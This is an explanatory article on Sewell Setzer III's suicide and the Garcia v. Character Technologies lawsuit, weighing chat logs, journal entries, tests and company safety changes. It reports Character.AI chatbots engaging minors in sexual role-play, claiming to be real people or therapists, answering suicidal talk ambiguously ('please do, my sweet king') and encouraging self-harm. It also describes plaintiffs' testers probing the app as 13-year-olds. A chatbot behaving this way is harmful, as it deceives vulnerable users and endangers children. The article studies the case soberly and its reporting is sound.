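# The death of Sewell Setzer III and the lawsuit Garcia v. Character Technologies

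## What happened, and who sued whom

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. For about ten months he had been role-playing on Character.AI, an app and website where people talk with chatbots that take on invented or imitated personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Jesse Barron, 2025) calls the lawsuit the first US federal case to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, ten months before the planned trial, and the court dismissed the case before a jury heard the evidence (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

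Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

Much of the public account of those ten months comes from Garcia's original complaint, the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024). A complaint opens a lawsuit and sets out what the plaintiff alleges, before she has had to prove any of it. Garcia's lawyers often used the phrase "on information and belief" to mark things she believed but did not know first-hand, including the date Sewell first opened the app.

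### How Character.AI worked

Sewell's last conversation was with a Character.AI character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. The company told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that a user had created it without permission from HBO or other rights holders. To create a character in 2023 or 2024, users filled in a short form with a name, a picture, a one-line tagline, a brief description, and a greeting to open each new conversation. They could also add a longer "definition", usually sample dialogue showing how the character should talk. They then chose whether to make the character available to everyone, to people with a link, or only to themselves.

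The greeting was the only line of the conversation that the character's creator wrote. The character's other lines came from the company's large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that builds a reply by repeatedly predicting the most likely next word from the words so far. Those words included the character's name, description and definition, which influenced the model's replies but did not determine them. Creators could see how many people had talked to their character but could not read the conversations. Users could also rewrite a character's replies, which became important later. The word "edited" appeared beneath any reply they changed.

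Who wrote the characters' words also mattered legally, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Roose observed that a suit over AI-generated text might fare better than the suits against social media companies, because the platform itself creates the text. Garcia's lawyers argued in the complaint that Character.AI was not a social media product, that the characters' replies were the company's own content, and that the users whom the company called "developers" had no real control over what their characters did.

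The app looked like an ordinary messaging service and showed the three dots that usually mean someone is typing. It displayed a notice in small type that the characters' words were made up. Paying subscribers could also hear characters speak in synthetic voices from about November 2023, and all users could from around March 2024. Garcia alleged, on information and belief, that Sewell used the voice feature after the company emailed him about it in January 2024.

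The basic app was free, and a premium tier at $9.99 a month added faster replies, priority access and early use of new features. The company's terms required users to be at least 13 in the United States and 16 in Europe, but the app had no parental controls or safety features specifically for minors when Roose wrote in October 2024. Garcia alleged that Apple's App Store had rated the app for ages 12 and up until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17 and up.

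If the figures in the complaint are right, subscriptions covered little of the cost of running Character.AI. Garcia's lawyers put the running costs at $30 million a month and the number of paying subscribers at about 139,000, which would bring in roughly $1.4 million a month. Because of this gap, they argued that the users' conversations were worth more to the company than the subscriptions, as material for training better models. Much of what they later asked the court to order was based on the same argument.

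### The ten months

Sewell turned 14 on 31 March 2023. His parents had separated when he was five, and Barron describes a close blended family in which Sewell spent half his time with his father, Sewell Setzer Jr., and half with his mother, stepfather and two small half-brothers. The dates below come from the complaint.

- 14 April 2023: Sewell starts using Character.AI (on information and belief).
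- May or June 2023: By now he is noticeably withdrawn and spends more time alone in his bedroom. He has left the school's junior varsity basketball team.
- August 2023: He is having serious trouble at school, where he is often tired and has stopped taking part in class.
- Late 2023: He begins paying for the premium tier with a cash card meant for vending-machine snacks.
- November and December 2023: His parents take him to a therapist, whom he sees five times. Neither they nor the therapist know about his use of the app.
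- 23 February 2024: He talks back to a teacher. His parents take his phone away until the end of the school year in May.
- 28 February 2024: He returns to his mother's house after two evenings with his father, finds the phone, exchanges messages with the Daenerys character, and dies that night.

His parents had been looking for an explanation. Barron reports that they had the passcode to his phone and found nothing alarming when they checked his social media, but that they did not know to look for Character.AI.

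The order of events is better established than the causes, since school discipline and a police report help fix some of the dates. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Sewell's mental health declined quickly and severely soon after he began using the app, and that the app caused the decline. The timing fits that claim, but it would also fit if Sewell turned to the app more and more because he was already becoming unhappy for other reasons. Roose, who had interviewed Garcia and seen chat logs and extracts from Sewell's journal, cautioned that adolescent mental health problems rarely have a single cause.

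### The plaintiffs and the defendants

Garcia, a lawyer, had never heard of Character.AI until the day after her son's death, when a detective told her it was the last app open on his phone. According to Barron, she spent the next two months recovering what she could of his conversations, then sent them to another lawyer. She sued on her own behalf and for Sewell's estate. His father later joined the case, and Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* names both parents as clients.

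The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented them. The Law Center is a Seattle firm founded by Matthew Bergman, a former asbestos lawyer who had already sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and others over harm to young users. Bergman brought in the Tech Justice Law Project, and Meetali Jain led its work on the case. The nonprofit Center for Humane Technology gave technical advice.

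The main defendant was Character Technologies, Inc., the company that makes Character.AI. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it after leaving Google in November 2021, and Garcia sued both men personally. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design that today's large language models are based on. De Freitas had led work on a chatbot at Google that Google declined to release. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and by March 2023 investors valued Character Technologies at $1 billion.

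Google came into the case partly because of that shared history and partly because of a deal it made five months after Sewell's death. On 2 August 2024 the founders told staff that Google would hire the two of them back, along with several colleagues, and license the company's language models. The complaint, citing press reports, puts the price at $2.7 billion. Shazeer received about $750 million of that, according to Barron. Character Technologies remained a separate company but stopped building its own models from scratch. Garcia also alleged that Google had helped create the app, which Google denied.

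Her lawyers predicted that the deal would leave behind nothing of lasting value. They said it came with 18 months of Google financing, which they described as a winding-down period. The company lasted some months longer than that, but announced on 12 October 2026 that it had filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure for reorganising or selling a company under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the app would close if no suitable buyer came forward.

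Garcia also sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, and fifty "Does", a placeholder name US lawyers use for people or companies they may identify later. Alphabet dropped out of the case in May 2025, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

### The eleven claims

The suit centred on product liability, a maker's responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning. Garcia brought her design and warning claims under both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability requires proof that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Negligence means that the maker failed to take reasonable care towards someone to whom it owed that care.

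| Claim in plain words | Count | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn users and parents of dangers | I (strict liability) | All |
| | IV (negligence) | Character Technologies |
| Defective design | II (strict liability) | Character Technologies and Google |
| | V (negligence) | Character Technologies |
| Sexual solicitation of a minor | III | Character Technologies |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | VI | All |
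| Wrongful death, a survivors' claim, and a parent's loss of companionship | VII, VIII, XI | All |
| Unjust enrichment | IX | All |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | X | All |

Strict liability applies to products, and in 2024 it was unclear whether a chatbot app counted as one. Garcia's lawyers argued that it did, because the app had a definite appearance on a phone, every downloaded copy was the same, and the company marketed it to millions of people. They wrote in the complaint that it was more than an "idea" or "information". They also argued that the company could have designed the app more safely by limiting it to adults, using the subscription fee as an age check, offering parental controls, or removing the features that made characters seem human.

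The solicitation claim relied on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim counts as negligence in itself. The law was a Florida statute against the sexual exploitation of children by computer. In her deceptive trade practices claim, Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that some claimed to be qualified therapists. The unjust enrichment claim covered Sewell's subscription fees and the personal data in his conversations, which she said the company had used to train its model.

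To win damages for the death itself, Garcia would have had to prove that the defendants' conduct caused it. Her lawyers relied on the timing of Sewell's decline, his last conversation, and his therapist's view that some kind of addiction was involved. The therapist did not know about Character.AI when forming that view.

### What Garcia asked the court to order

Garcia sought compensation for Sewell's suffering, his medical care and lost future earnings, and her own loss, along with punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. She also sought to make the company warn that the app was unsuitable for minors and filter both what users typed and what the model produced. The company would also have to disclose how it had collected minors' data and which models it had trained on that data, label and track such data in future, and limit its use in training.

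The most severe remedy on the list was "algorithmic disgorgement", the deletion of models built with improperly obtained data. Unlike a fine, deletion takes away whatever the model has learned, and it could have cost a company whose main asset was its model far more than damages.

Defendants in US civil cases usually begin with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim, so Garcia could survive the motion without proving her allegations. If a case continues, the next stages are discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and trial. The parties can settle at any stage, and if the case is then dismissed with prejudice, the plaintiff cannot bring the same claims again.

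Garcia's lawyers filed an amended complaint on 9 November 2024, according to the Tech Policy Press case tracker. By May 2025, the judge was also considering a claim, not in the original complaint, that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies.

### The first responses

Google denied any part in making the app. In CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, a spokesperson said Google had not yet used the technology it licensed in August. Google also told Roose that the licence covered only the underlying models and gave it no access to user data. That leaves part of Garcia's complaint about data unanswered, because a company can receive a model trained on people's conversations without receiving the conversations themselves. In January 2025 Google's lawyers told the court that the company had "no role" in the suicide and "does not belong in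 the case", Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

Character Technologies said it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and pointed to new safety measures. Central Florida Public Media's *Orlando mother sues over AI platform's role in boy's death by suicide* lists them: a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases, a model for under-18s that was less likely to produce suggestive content, a clearer reminder that the characters were not people, and a notice after an hour's use. Bergman called these "baby steps". Roose found that the pop-up was not active in February 2024, when Sewell died.

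The company also disputed part of the evidence. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten some of the characters' replies and had written the most sexually graphic ones himself. Roose reported that most of the messages Sewell received showed no sign of editing. Garcia's lawyers had also seen the "edited" label on some messages. They could not recover the original replies but wrote that the company should have them.

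## What the chats, journal and other records show

Most of what the public knows about Sewell's state of mind comes from his chats and a handwritten journal, both of which his mother found after he died. She got into his Character.AI profile by resetting his iCloud password, but Barron reports that she recovered only some of his conversations. Sewell had at least two usernames and wrote under several invented names, including "Daenero" and "Aegon". Garcia's lawyers warned in the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* that he might have had other accounts. The public has therefore seen only what the plaintiffs and a few journalists selected.

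### The role-play and "coming home"

In the spring of 2023 Sewell tried various characters, including a schoolteacher and a therapist, and some of the chats turned sexual early on. By the summer he was talking to Daenerys almost every day in a long-running romantic and sexual role-play. Garcia's lawyers alleged that he mentioned his age in some chats and that the sexual role-play continued anyway. Roose (2024), in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, also describes more ordinary chats, in which Sewell updated the character on his life dozens of times a day and treated it as a friend who would listen without judging him.

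The talk of "coming home" began late in 2023, according to Barron. Sewell apologised to Daenerys for taking so long and promised that everything would be all right once they were together. The character urged him to come home as quickly as possible. The conversation then returned to romance, and the character asked him to ignore the interest of other women.

The judge's May 2025 order, which Garcia (2025) attached to her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, quotes the lines just before that request. Sewell had called his world cruel and himself meaningless, but he promised to "keep living and trying to get back to you". He also asked Daenerys not to hurt herself. In that exchange, getting back to Daenerys was a reason to stay alive. In February he used similar words just before he died, so the phrase did not mean the same thing throughout the chats.

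### The exchanges about suicide

Sewell told at least two characters that he was thinking of suicide. The first, in September 2023, was a therapist character called "Are-you-feeling-okay". It asked him not to do it and suggested that he talk to family or friends, or contact a suicide hotline. He answered that it didn't understand. His parents first took him to a human therapist about two months later, without knowing about this conversation.

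The better-known exchange, with Daenerys, took place that winter, and the published accounts give different parts of it. In Roose's extract, Sewell said that he sometimes thought about killing himself, and the character asked why. When he said that he wanted to be free from the world and from himself, it replied in part, "I won't let you hurt yourself". Sewell then suggested that they could die together. Barron's account continues from there. The character asked why he wanted to die, expressed dismay at his answer and asked whether he had a plan. Sewell replied with a fantasy better suited to the show's medieval world than to Orlando. A few minutes later they returned to the romantic role-play.

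Garcia's lawyers concentrated on one reply, which seems to come from the same conversation. Sewell had said that he was considering something but did not know whether it would work or be painless. In the complaint, they quote the character's answer as "That's not a reason not to go through with it" and treat it as encouragement. Two news reports based on the lawsuit, ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* and The Independent's *The disturbing messages shared between AI Chatbot and teen*, give a longer version that opens with "Don't talk that way" and has "not a good reason" instead of "not a reason".

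With the missing words restored, the reply could be a clumsy attempt to dissuade him by saying that fear of pain was a poor reason to stay alive when there were better ones. That reading is charitable, and a distressed 14-year-old could easily have taken the sentence as encouragement. Neither version directed him to anyone who could help.

The lawyers also alleged that the character brought up suicide "over and over". In the chats, a question about a suicide plan led to more role-play, whereas crisis counsellors ask directly about suicide to assess the danger and get the person help.

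Some later accounts make claims that the chats don't support. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), for example, reported that the character did not de-escalate the situation at any stage, but the replies in Roose and Barron contradict this. Garcia made a narrower criticism in her testimony: the chatbot never told Sewell that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a human who could help. Nothing in the published Daenerys chats contradicts her. The hotline suggestion came from the therapist character, five months before Sewell died.

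### The last messages

On 28 February Sewell promised Daenerys that he would come home, and the character asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it replied, "please do, my sweet king".

Garcia's lawyers read this as the app encouraging a child to kill himself. It can also be read as the model continuing a love story in which "home" meant a reunion, and Barron found a pattern in the chats that supports this second reading. The character tried to dissuade Sewell when he used words such as "suicide", but encouraged him when he wrote about getting to Daenerys or seeing her soon. A language model generates each reply from the text before it, so it can easily continue a romantic scene without detecting what the user means.

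That helps explain the reply, but it is a weaker excuse for the design. Sewell had already told the same character plainly that he thought about suicide, and a safety system that took account of those messages might have treated "coming home" differently. Former Google employees told Barron that indirect talk of suicide had already been a serious worry on Meena, the chatbot that Shazeer and De Freitas worked on before they left the company. The team could get good responses to explicit statements but had much more trouble with hints and metaphors.

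The published ending is also incomplete. In September 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court about another message Sewell had sent to the character minutes before his death. They called it the most significant evidence so far. The message might settle what Sewell meant by "home", but its words are blacked out in the public copy of the filing. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to read her son's final words because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

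### Who wrote the characters' lines

Because users could edit replies, some of the lines under Daenerys's name may be Sewell's. The "edited" label shows that someone changed a reply, but not what it originally said. Garcia's lawyers conceded that they could not tell whether the originals were more or less harmful than the versions they found. They added, on information and belief, that messages in their screenshots without the label had not been edited.

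Character Technologies told Roose that someone, presumably Sewell, had edited some of the more graphic replies. Ruoti, speaking for the company, went further and told CBS News that Sewell had written the most graphic ones. Nobody outside the case can check Ruoti's claim without the company's logs. He was talking about sexually explicit replies, so even if he was right, his claim does not apply to the exchange about suicide or the last messages.

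Editing can also affect replies that carry no label. If the model treated a rewritten line as part of the conversation, its next replies would have followed on from what Sewell wrote. The plaintiffs' September 2025 filing adds that he created characters himself, so he would also have helped write their descriptions. Both points make him more of a co-author of the role-play than the complaint suggests, but they do much less to rebut the charge that the app let a 14-year-old take part in it.

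### The journal

Sewell wrote the journal by hand, apparently for himself, so the editing problem does not arise. In one undated entry, according to the complaint, he wrote that he could not go a day without Daenerys, and that when they were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy". On 23 February, the day he lost his phone, he wrote that he was hurting because he could not stop thinking about "Dany" and would do anything to be with her again. In another entry he listed things he was grateful for, including his life, not being lonely and his experiences with Daenerys.

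Other entries are about leaving the real world. Sewell wrote that he liked staying in his room because he began to detach from "reality" there and felt happier and closer to Dany. Barron quotes him hoping to "heal soon, and shift soon", and planning to shift to Westeros, the fictional setting of *Game of Thrones*. In his last entry, he wrote 29 times down a page that he would shift. Garcia told CBS News that her son believed he could enter Daenerys's world by ending his life in this one. The entries are consistent with that belief, but "shift" is nearly as ambiguous as "home", and his hope to heal seems at odds with a plan to die.

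Accounts differ on whether Sewell thought Daenerys was real. Roose wrote that Sewell knew he was not talking to a person, while Garcia's lawyers alleged that he was too young to understand this. He may have known that Daenerys was a chatbot and still felt that she was real. The lawyers themselves quote a Google research paper, co-written by Shazeer and De Freitas, which observes that people apply social expectations to humanlike chatbots even when they know the chatbots are not human.

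The journal is strong evidence that Setzer was attached to the Daenerys chatbot. It is weaker evidence of what caused his unhappiness, because a boy who was already miserable might also have written that he felt more at peace with Daenerys.

### School, therapy and police records

The school cited Sewell six times for lateness and once disciplined him for falling asleep in class. Garcia's lawyers blamed lack of sleep caused by the app. Barron gives one dated example that supports their claim. On 31 August 2023, the day after a very long session on Character.AI, Sewell received his first demerit after falling asleep in class. Two more demerits followed in September and seven in October, for talking, leaving class and other misbehaviour as well as lateness. By February he was on behavioural probation, one step from expulsion. School records cannot show what kept him awake on the other nights,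 but the company's logs could, since they would record when he was using the app.

The therapist who saw him five times diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. Roose names the second as disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a childhood condition marked by lasting irritability and severe outbursts. Sewell had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, but his mother said he had no serious behavioural or mental health problems before 2023.

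The therapist talked to his parents about dopamine and social media addiction and advised less time on social media. Garcia's lawyers used this as evidence against Character.AI, arguing that the therapist had seen the addiction but not known its source. That may be right, but the therapist had never heard about the app and so could not identify it as the cause, and the lawyers insisted that Character.AI was not social media.

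Sewell's efforts to stay on the app are better evidence of dependence. According to the complaint, he sneaked his phone back when his parents took it, looked for old devices, and once used his mother's computer to create a new email address for another Character.AI account. After they took the phone in February, he tried his mother's Kindle and her work computer.

According to Garcia's lawyers, the police report records that Sewell's last act before his death was to log on to Character.AI and tell Daenerys that he was coming home. This independently supports the claim that he was using the app right up to his death, but it cannot establish why he died. Barron reports that the police also found signs of preparation on the phone. If he died within seconds of the last reply, as the lawyers alleged, he must have made those preparations earlier. The final reply may have encouraged him, but it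 is unlikely to have given him the idea.

### Did the app cause his death?

Garcia's lawyers alleged that the defendants "proximately caused" Sewell's depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, meaning that the connection was close enough to make them legally responsible. This is a stronger claim than that the app contributed. Something contributes to a death if it helped make the death more likely. The app would have caused the death, in the usual sense, if Sewell would not have died as he did without it, even if other causes were also necessary.

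The evidence that the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death is good, and it is strongest for the last week. Sewell wrote that he was in pain without Daenerys, tried two other devices, searched the house for his phone, and went back to the character as soon as he found the phone. Garcia first saw this as withdrawal from an addiction. She later told Barron that it looked more like grief, and that by taking the phone she had unknowingly cut her son off from someone he loved.

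It is harder to show that the app started his decline. He had a developmental condition, he told one character that nobody loved him, and he told Daenerys that he hated himself and his body. He was close to expulsion and had just lost his phone for three months. There was also a firearm in the home. ClickOrlando's *Artificial intelligence company seeks dismissal of lawsuit over 14-year-old's suicide* (2025) reported that, according to the lawsuit, it was stored in compliance with Florida law. Access to a gun makes a suicidal crisis more likely to end in death, whatever caused the crisis.

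Some of these facts may be consistent with Garcia's explanation. If the app kept Sewell awake, and lack of sleep led to trouble at school and then to the confiscation of his phone, those events were part of how the app harmed him. If he was already becoming depressed in early 2023, the depression could have led both to the trouble at school and to the hours he spent with Daenerys. Either sequence would have left much the same records from May 2023 onwards. Telling them apart would require good evidence about his mood and sleep before April, and there is little of that apart from his mother's recollection.

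However his decline began, it might have helped him survive if the Daenerys character had stopped the role-play that night and directed him to a crisis line. He had dismissed similar advice from the therapist character in September, though he was far more attached to Daenerys.

### Why one case cannot give a rate of harm

One death cannot show how often Character.AI harms its users, however strong the evidence about Sewell. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many young people use the app and how many have been harmed. Roose reported more than 20 million users in total, but Ruoti would not tell him how many were under 18. Some teenagers in any group of millions will die by suicide, so researchers would also need to compare users with similar teenagers who do not use such apps. Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher whom Roose interviewed, did not think AI companions were inherently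 dangerous, but she saw evidence of danger for users who were depressed, chronically lonely or going through change.

In October 2024 Roose called claims about the mental health effects of companion apps largely unproven. A single survey of users could not settle the question. As in Sewell's case, it would be unclear whether unhappiness led people to companion chatbots, the chatbots made people unhappier, or both. Researchers would have to follow a large group of teenagers from before they first used a companion chatbot and compare them with similar teenagers who never used one.

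## What tests of the app and company documents show

Garcia's lawyers did not have the company's logs when they sued, so they tested the app themselves. In June and August 2024, two testers registered as 13-year-olds and used Character.AI for about two hours in all. The lawyers knew what the testers had typed, so these chats don't raise the same doubts about missing and edited messages as Sewell's chats. But they only show how the app behaved with the testers, months after Sewell died.

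### The tests of June and August 2024

The June tester created three characters, each with a written instruction never to do a particular thing. One, based on Beth Dutton from the television series *Yellowstone*, was told never to kiss anyone. According to Garcia's lawyers, it kissed the tester after a few exchanges. "Maggie Lawson" was told never to tell a story but told one as soon as the tester asked. "Clean Talker" was told never to swear but listed swear words on request. When the tester asked again in a new chat, it hesitated at first but then gave some.

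In another June chat, the tester wrote "I don't want to be here anymore". The character had expressed worry that the idea was too dangerous, but it still urged the tester to "come to my reality". This resembles Sewell's last exchange with Daenerys. The lawyers had probably read his chats by then, so the tester may have known what wording to try. The test suggests that the app still had this weakness four months after his death, but it does not measure how often other users would encounter it.

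The August tester gave a date of birth that made the user 13 that day, and began talking to characters that the app recommended. When the tester asked "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, it replied that it was a real person and not a bot. Elsewhere in the tests, characters told a supposed 13-year-old how to get drugs and hide them from parents. However, a "Dating Coach" character advised the tester not to rush into sex.

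Two of the recommended characters engaged in sexual role-play with the August tester. In one chat, the tester wrote 80 words and the app generated 4,135. The app's content filter triggered a pop-up about an inappropriate reply eight times during the test, but the sexual role-play continued.

The eight pop-ups are more damaging to the company than the word count because they show that it already had software that could recognise the problem. The software blocked individual replies but let the chat continue, even though the user had registered as a 13-year-old. The word count is weaker evidence, since characters often write long replies and a user can steer a scene with very few words.

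The tests were weak as experiments, partly because they had no control group. The testers could have repeated the chats on a rival chatbot, or from an account registered to an adult to see whether the app treated children differently. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, as Clean Talker did, so a handful of chats cannot show how often the app fails. The testers worked for one side, and its lawyers chose which transcripts to file. The lawyers acknowledged that in some chats the sexual content began only after flirtation. One of the two transcripts, for example, opens with a suggestive scene, and the tester compliments the character before the chat goes further.

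The testers also used a later version of the app than Sewell did. Garcia alleged, on information and belief, that the company changed the app's settings around July 2024, between the two rounds of tests. Some App Store reviewers complained that the app had allowed much more graphic chats before the change. If they were right, the August test may understate what Sewell could have encountered.

These weaknesses matter less for the narrow claim that the app could engage in sexual role-play with a user registered as 13, because one recorded example is enough to prove it. Journalists with no stake in Garcia's case later reported other failures. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a state lawsuit against Character Technologies and its founders, describes two of them. In November 2024 a reporter for the website Futurism registered as a 16-year-old and found a character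 that encouraged extreme dieting. A warning appeared only after the harmful exchange and did not end the chat. In December 2025 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that researchers had logged in with a false age, clicked past a suicide-prevention message and kept chatting.

### Who writes a character's words

Garcia's lawyers also intended the three June characters to keep Character Technologies from relying on Section 230. They argued that if the model ignored a creator's instructions, the creator could not be the author of its replies.

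In a document for creators, the company explained that the app displayed the creator's name beside a character's greeting because "the system did not generate this text". This implies that the system generated the character's later messages.

The tests are less conclusive. All three instructions were prohibitions, and in two tests the tester then asked for what the instructions ruled out, so the model had to disobey either the character's creator or the person in the chat. A fairer test would also have counted how often characters kept to the name, history and manner their creators gave them.

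Even a clear failure to follow instructions shows only that the creator lacked control, not that anyone at the company chose the words. The lawyers answered that the company had made the choices that mattered. They blamed the failures on training data full of sexual material and on training that made the model too agreeable, neither of which a creator could change. The Kentucky Attorney General similarly argues that harmful replies come from the company's system and "not from a user's independent expression". This argument is persuasive for individual replies, but less so for a character's personality or opening scene, which a user may have written.

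### The alleged design defects

Many of the alleged defects concerned how human the characters seemed. Garcia's lawyers objected to the typing dots, since a language model does not stop to consider its words as a person does. They also objected to stuttering, fillers such as "Uhm", realistic voices and characters calling themselves "I". They proposed removing all of these features.

Individually, these features are weak evidence of a defect. Chatbots of all kinds say "I", and the dots also show that a reply is coming. A role-playing character that could not say "I" would hardly be a character, so removing the word might have ended the product rather than made it safer.

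More seriously, the lawyers alleged that many characters, perhaps most, insisted they were real people when users asked. The small notice on the screen read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" This did not rule out a person typing the replies, since a human role-player also makes things up. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a company help page for users who suspected that a real person was typing. It explained that characters were "good at pretending to be real".

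Until late 2025, according to Kentucky, the app relied on whatever date of birth a user typed in. But even a perfect age check would have let Sewell in, because he was 14 and the company's terms allowed Americans to join at 13. The August tester had also declared an age that the company accepted. Neither had a safer version of the app for children. Garcia's other proposals, an adults-only rule and parental controls, would have been more likely to make a difference.

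The App Store rating mattered mainly to parents. Garcia alleged, on information and belief, that the company had misdescribed the app to get its original 12+ rating. That rating was lower than the company's own minimum age. Her lawyers dated the change to 17+ using reviews by children who complained that they could no longer get in.

Sewell downloaded the app from the App Store. A 17+ rating might have alerted his parents if they had seen it, or blocked the download if they had set age limits on his phone. He could also have reached Character.AI through a web browser.

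### The evidence on Google

There is better evidence of what Google knew than of what it did. Garcia's lawyers, citing press reports, wrote that Google had refused to release Meena, De Freitas's earlier chatbot, because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google also declined to build the founders' technology into its voice assistant. The Google paper that Shazeer and De Freitas co-wrote, which warned about humanlike chatbots, was about LaMDA, Meena's successor.

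The founders therefore knew about at least some of the risks before they launched Character.AI. In an April 2023 interview quoted by the Kentucky Attorney General, Shazeer said large companies were concerned about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster.

None of this shows that Google helped to build the app. If anything, Google had acted cautiously by refusing to release Meena. As evidence of Google's involvement in Character.AI, the lawyers cited a cloud computing partnership announced in May 2023 and an investment they valued at hundreds of millions of dollars in cash, cloud services and specialised chips. The trade-press article they cited for the investment had a headline about money Google was going to invest. Cloud companies also rent computing power to many businesses whose products they do not design. The deal that took the founders back to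 Google could not have contributed to Sewell's death because it came afterwards.

Garcia made several allegations that would have tied Google more closely to the app, but only on information and belief:

- Google contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.
- The founders and Google understood that the two men would have to leave in order to get around Google's safety policies.
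- Google was instrumental in designing and marketing the app, although its policies kept its own name off it.
- Google would build the company's language model into Gemini, its own AI model.

Proving any of these would probably have required internal documents or testimony. Nolan (2025) reported in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide* that Google denied helping to develop the app's products and that Shazeer had become a co-lead of Gemini. His new role doesn't show whether Google put Character Technologies' model into Gemini. Kentucky's lawsuit names the company and both founders as defendants, but not Google.

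### Imitations of Sewell and the Kentucky chats

On 19 March 2025 Garcia found a character on the app based on her son. Her lawyers ran a simple search and found several more with his name and picture. They said the characters tried to imitate his personality and that one offered calls in his voice. Nolan saw profiles and automated messages that referred to an AI girlfriend.

Character Technologies removed the characters for breaking its terms of service. It said that users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day and that it kept adding to its list of blocked characters. Staff could not check that many by hand, but the volume does not explain why the company had still not blocked Setzer's name five months after his mother sued it. By October 2024, the BBC had already found characters imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

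The imitations are evidence of poor moderation, but they barely support Garcia's argument about who writes a character's words, because users supplied the names and pictures, and probably the greetings too. That user-supplied material is the part of the app most like ordinary social media.

The chats in Kentucky's complaint are more direct evidence of how the model replies. Attorney General Russell Coleman sued in January 2026 with the most serious passages blacked out, and filed an unredacted version on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several exchanges that the state dates to 2025. When a user was unhappy about their appearance, one character insulted them and recommended not eating. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-injury. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre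 to report that a character had mocked them as mentally ill and told them to kill themselves. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, the help centre sent an automated reply promising to look into it.

Kentucky presents these as real users' chats, which would make them better evidence of ordinary use than Garcia's tests. But Horwitz found that their circumstances were unclear, and the state alleged that some of those involved were children without giving everyone's age. Readers cannot tell from a few short extracts what came before them or whether a user had edited earlier replies. The chats also date from at least ten months after Sewell's death. WKMS (2026), a Kentucky public radio station, reported that after the January filing the company promised to "defend our technology and our commitment to user safety".

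Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to get the app to produce replies like those alleged and could not. This does little to rebut the allegations, because the company had changed the app by then and one reporter could easily miss a rare failure.

### The safety changes and what they can prove

Character Technologies announced its first major set of changes on 22 October 2024, the date on Garcia's complaint. The Kentucky Attorney General lists the later changes and their alleged weaknesses.

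| Date | Change | Alleged weakness |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Suicide-prevention pop-up, altered model for under-18s, clearer disclaimer, notice after an hour's use | Warnings could come too late and did not end the chat |
| December 2024 | Under-18s limited to characters that staff had reviewed, and no longer able to create public ones; stronger disclaimers on "therapist" and "doctor" characters | The company did not ban the "therapist" and "doctor" characters |
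| March 2025 | Reports for parents on time spent and favourite characters | Parents could not see the chats, and a child could avoid the reports by changing an email address |
| November 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, with new age checks | Children could still get in with a false date of birth |

The company announced the last change on 29 October 2025 and limited how long under-18s could chat until it took effect. Teenagers could still use other features, including "Stories", in which they set up scenes between characters. Kentucky alleged that some of these scenes were violent or sexually explicit.

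Kentucky also argued that the 2025 chats would not have happened if the earlier changes had worked. Those chats suggest that the changes were not enough, but the changes could still have made such chats much rarer. To find out, researchers would need the number of harmful chats before and after each change. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general told the company's bankruptcy court on 14 October 2026 that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

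For Garcia's case, the changes were most useful as evidence that the company could have built a safer app. By the end of 2025 it had adopted versions of several measures that her lawyers had proposed, including clearer disclaimers, tools for parents and an adults-only rule for open-ended chat. Some of these would have been possible in 2023, since a pop-up triggered by certain phrases, a report on time spent and a higher age rating need no advance in AI. Age checks that don't rely on the user's word are harder, so their introduction in 2025 is weaker evidence of what the company could have done two years earlier.

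Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove that the maker was negligent, that the product was defective or that it needed a warning. Without this rule, companies might put off repairs for fear of creating evidence against themselves. A later fix also doesn't necessarily mean the product was unsafe, because a company may improve a product that was already reasonably safe.

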